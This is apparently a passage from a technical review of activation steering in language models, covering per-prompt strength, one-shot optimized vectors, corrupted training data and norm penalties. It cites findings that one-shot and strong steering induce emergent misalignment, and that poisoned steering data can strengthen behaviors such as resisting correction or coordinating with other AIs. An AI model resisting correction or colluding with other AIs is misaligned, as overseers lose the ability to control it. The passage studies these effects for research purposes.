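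Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tested one way to predict how much steering strength a prompt needs, using 100 concepts. For each prompt, they computed the activation difference between the plain prompt and a version that asked for the concept, then recorded the strength at which the concept first appeared in steered text. Prompts with similar differences did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.03).

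Their explanation is that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same activation difference. Some mixtures may make the target concept easier to trigger and others harder. The result fits this explanation, but errors in judging when a concept first appears would also weaken the correlation.

Gao and colleagues also removed the part of the steering vector at right angles to each prompt's own difference. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. However, removing this part also shortens the vector, so the perturbation was smaller at the same nominal strength, which alone could explain both results.

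A rule can adjust the strength for each prompt, and the basin method of Finlayson and colleagues gained most on text for which nobody had tuned a fixed strength. Some rules adjust the direction as well:

- *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes vectors whose lengths differ between harmless and malicious prompts.
- *Learning to Steer* (2025) trains a small network to predict a vector from the input.
- *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) runs an audio model on each input with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and uses the difference in activations.

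The last of these needs extra computation for every input. A trained rule avoids this but may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

### Vectors optimized from one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) introduced a way to make a steering vector from a single example. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the vector to make a chosen response more likely. Gao and colleagues used this method with a limit on length:

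‖v‖ ≤ w‖v_d‖

Here v_d is the activation difference for that prompt, and w ranged from 0.1 to 2. They also made the model's original response less likely. They used the resulting vectors to map how steering affects that one prompt and did not measure how well the vectors transferred to other prompts.

A linear model shows what transfer would require. Let q₁ be the concept gradient on the training prompt and ρ the wanted rise in the score. The shortest vector that achieves this rise is ρq₁/‖q₁‖². On a second prompt, with gradient q₂, the same vector raises the score by

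ρ (q₁·q₂) / ‖q₁‖²

If the two gradients have the same length, this is ρ times the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, half the effect carries over, and beyond 90 degrees the effect reverses. The vector only just reaches the target on its own prompt, so it has no margin to absorb any loss.

A vector optimized on one example can still have a broad effect. In the post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimized a vector on a single example of harmful code. The vector also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code.

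A large training set does not guarantee transfer either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimized a vector on 48,000 examples of a numerical task with four integers as input. The vector worked on new integers but failed when the format changed, for example when the integers were written as English words.

Two studies varied the length of a steering vector while keeping its direction fixed, and neither result favors the smallest perturbation. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems was highest at about one to three times the vector's original length. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a moderate strength caused the most emergent misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, and that stronger steering severely damaged the text. However, these experiments don't test the effect of limiting the norm during optimization, because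 such a limit can also change the vector's direction. To test that, researchers would have to optimize a new vector under each limit and compare the vectors on new prompts.

### Corrupted training examples

Bad training data can change a steering vector's length, its direction or both. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the data for six behaviors in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering generally still worked when 10 to 20% of the examples were bad, but often got worse when more were.

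One kind of corruption swapped the two answers in some of the pairs. Each swapped pair roughly cancels a correct one, so if a fraction f of the pairs are swapped, the mean difference becomes about

(1 − 2f)v

Swapping 20% of the labels shortened the vector to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% shortened it to 20%, but its direction hardly changed. Replacing examples with random strings of characters also shortened the vector and barely turned it. Anderson and colleagues kept the steering strength fixed in these tests, and point out that retuning it would remove almost all the damage from swapped labels.

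The local minimum-norm step uses only the direction of v, so shortening v does no harm if the target score is set independently. But Activation-LQR sets its targets in proportion to the length of the mean difference, so swapping 20% of the labels would lower its targets by about 40%.

Examples of a different behavior are more harmful because they turn the vector. If w is the steering vector for that behavior, the mixture gives

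(1 − f)v + fw

In one test, the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors are equally long and 30% of the examples for one behavior are replaced with examples of the other, the resulting vector is 45% shorter than the original and points 24 degrees away from it. Increasing the steering strength can restore the length but not the direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, this kind of corruption weakened the intended behavior and strengthened the injected one.

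Anderson and colleagues also replaced the ordinary mean with an estimate that gives less weight to examples far from the center. This removed most of the damage from random text and swapped labels. The estimate was less reliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. In one case, it gave less weight to the good examples and turned the vector further toward the injected behavior.

### Is a norm penalty a form of regularization?

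In statistics, penalizing the size of a model's coefficients, called regularization, often improves its predictions on new data. It helps most when there are few examples and many coefficients. A steering vector optimized on one prompt has thousands of coefficients, so limiting its length might also help it work on other prompts.

Suppose the concept gradient on a new prompt is g + e, where g is the average gradient and e is random variation with an average of zero and covariance Σ. If a vector x should raise the score by ρ, the expected squared error is

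E[((g + e)·x − ρ)²] = (g·x − ρ)² + xᵀΣx

If gradients vary equally in every direction, then Σ = σ²I and the last term is σ²‖x‖². Penalizing squared length is then exactly right, and the best vector is

x = ρg / (‖g‖² + σ²)

This perturbation points in the same direction as the downstream minimum-norm step for the average gradient but is slightly shorter. Adding a component at right angles to g would make the effect more variable without increasing its average.

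If the variation is uneven, the penalty should be xᵀΣx, and the best direction is Σ⁻¹g. A penalty on ordinary length can then be badly misleading because it treats all coordinates alike. In the earlier example of variable gain, the variance along one coordinate was 6,400 times the variance along the other.

A norm penalty can cancel the benefit of fitting a vector to many prompts. The average squared error over many prompts already includes an estimate of xᵀΣx, so a vector fitted to them avoids erratic directions without any penalty. In the variable-gain example, such a vector lowers the score on almost no inputs. With a penalty of ‖x‖² added, the fitted vector lowers the score on 15% of inputs, and with a very large penalty it does so on 30%, the same as the shortest step.

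With few prompts, the data contain little information about which directions are erratic, so a penalty on length is easier to justify. *Activation Flow* provides some support for this. Its variant that used only the Jacobian's five strongest directions usually did better on new questions, even though it missed its training targets. Dropping the weaker directions always shortens the vector in a single linear step. But the experiment didn't penalize length directly, and its later steps used new Jacobians, so the total perturbation may not have been shorter.

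A penalty can also suppress the useful part of a change. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained a model to move its activations along a chosen direction, with a penalty on movement in other directions. At a penalty weight of 16, the model moved only 0.5% as far along the chosen direction as it did without the penalty. The paper calls this result uninformative because the penalty suppressed the whole change.

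Researchers could check whether concept gradients vary equally in every direction by computing them on many prompts and estimating Σ, but none of the experiments above did this. The corruption study offers only indirect evidence, because it concerns variation in activations, whereas the formula depends on variation in gradients. Several of the robust averaging methods it tested were designed for data that vary equally in every direction, and most of them barely improved on the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the activations did not fit the methods' assumptions, and that having more dimensions than examples worsened the results.

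Regularization reduces errors caused by too little data. It can do little for the datasets where Braun's vectors had already stabilized, because the required direction there varies from prompt to prompt.
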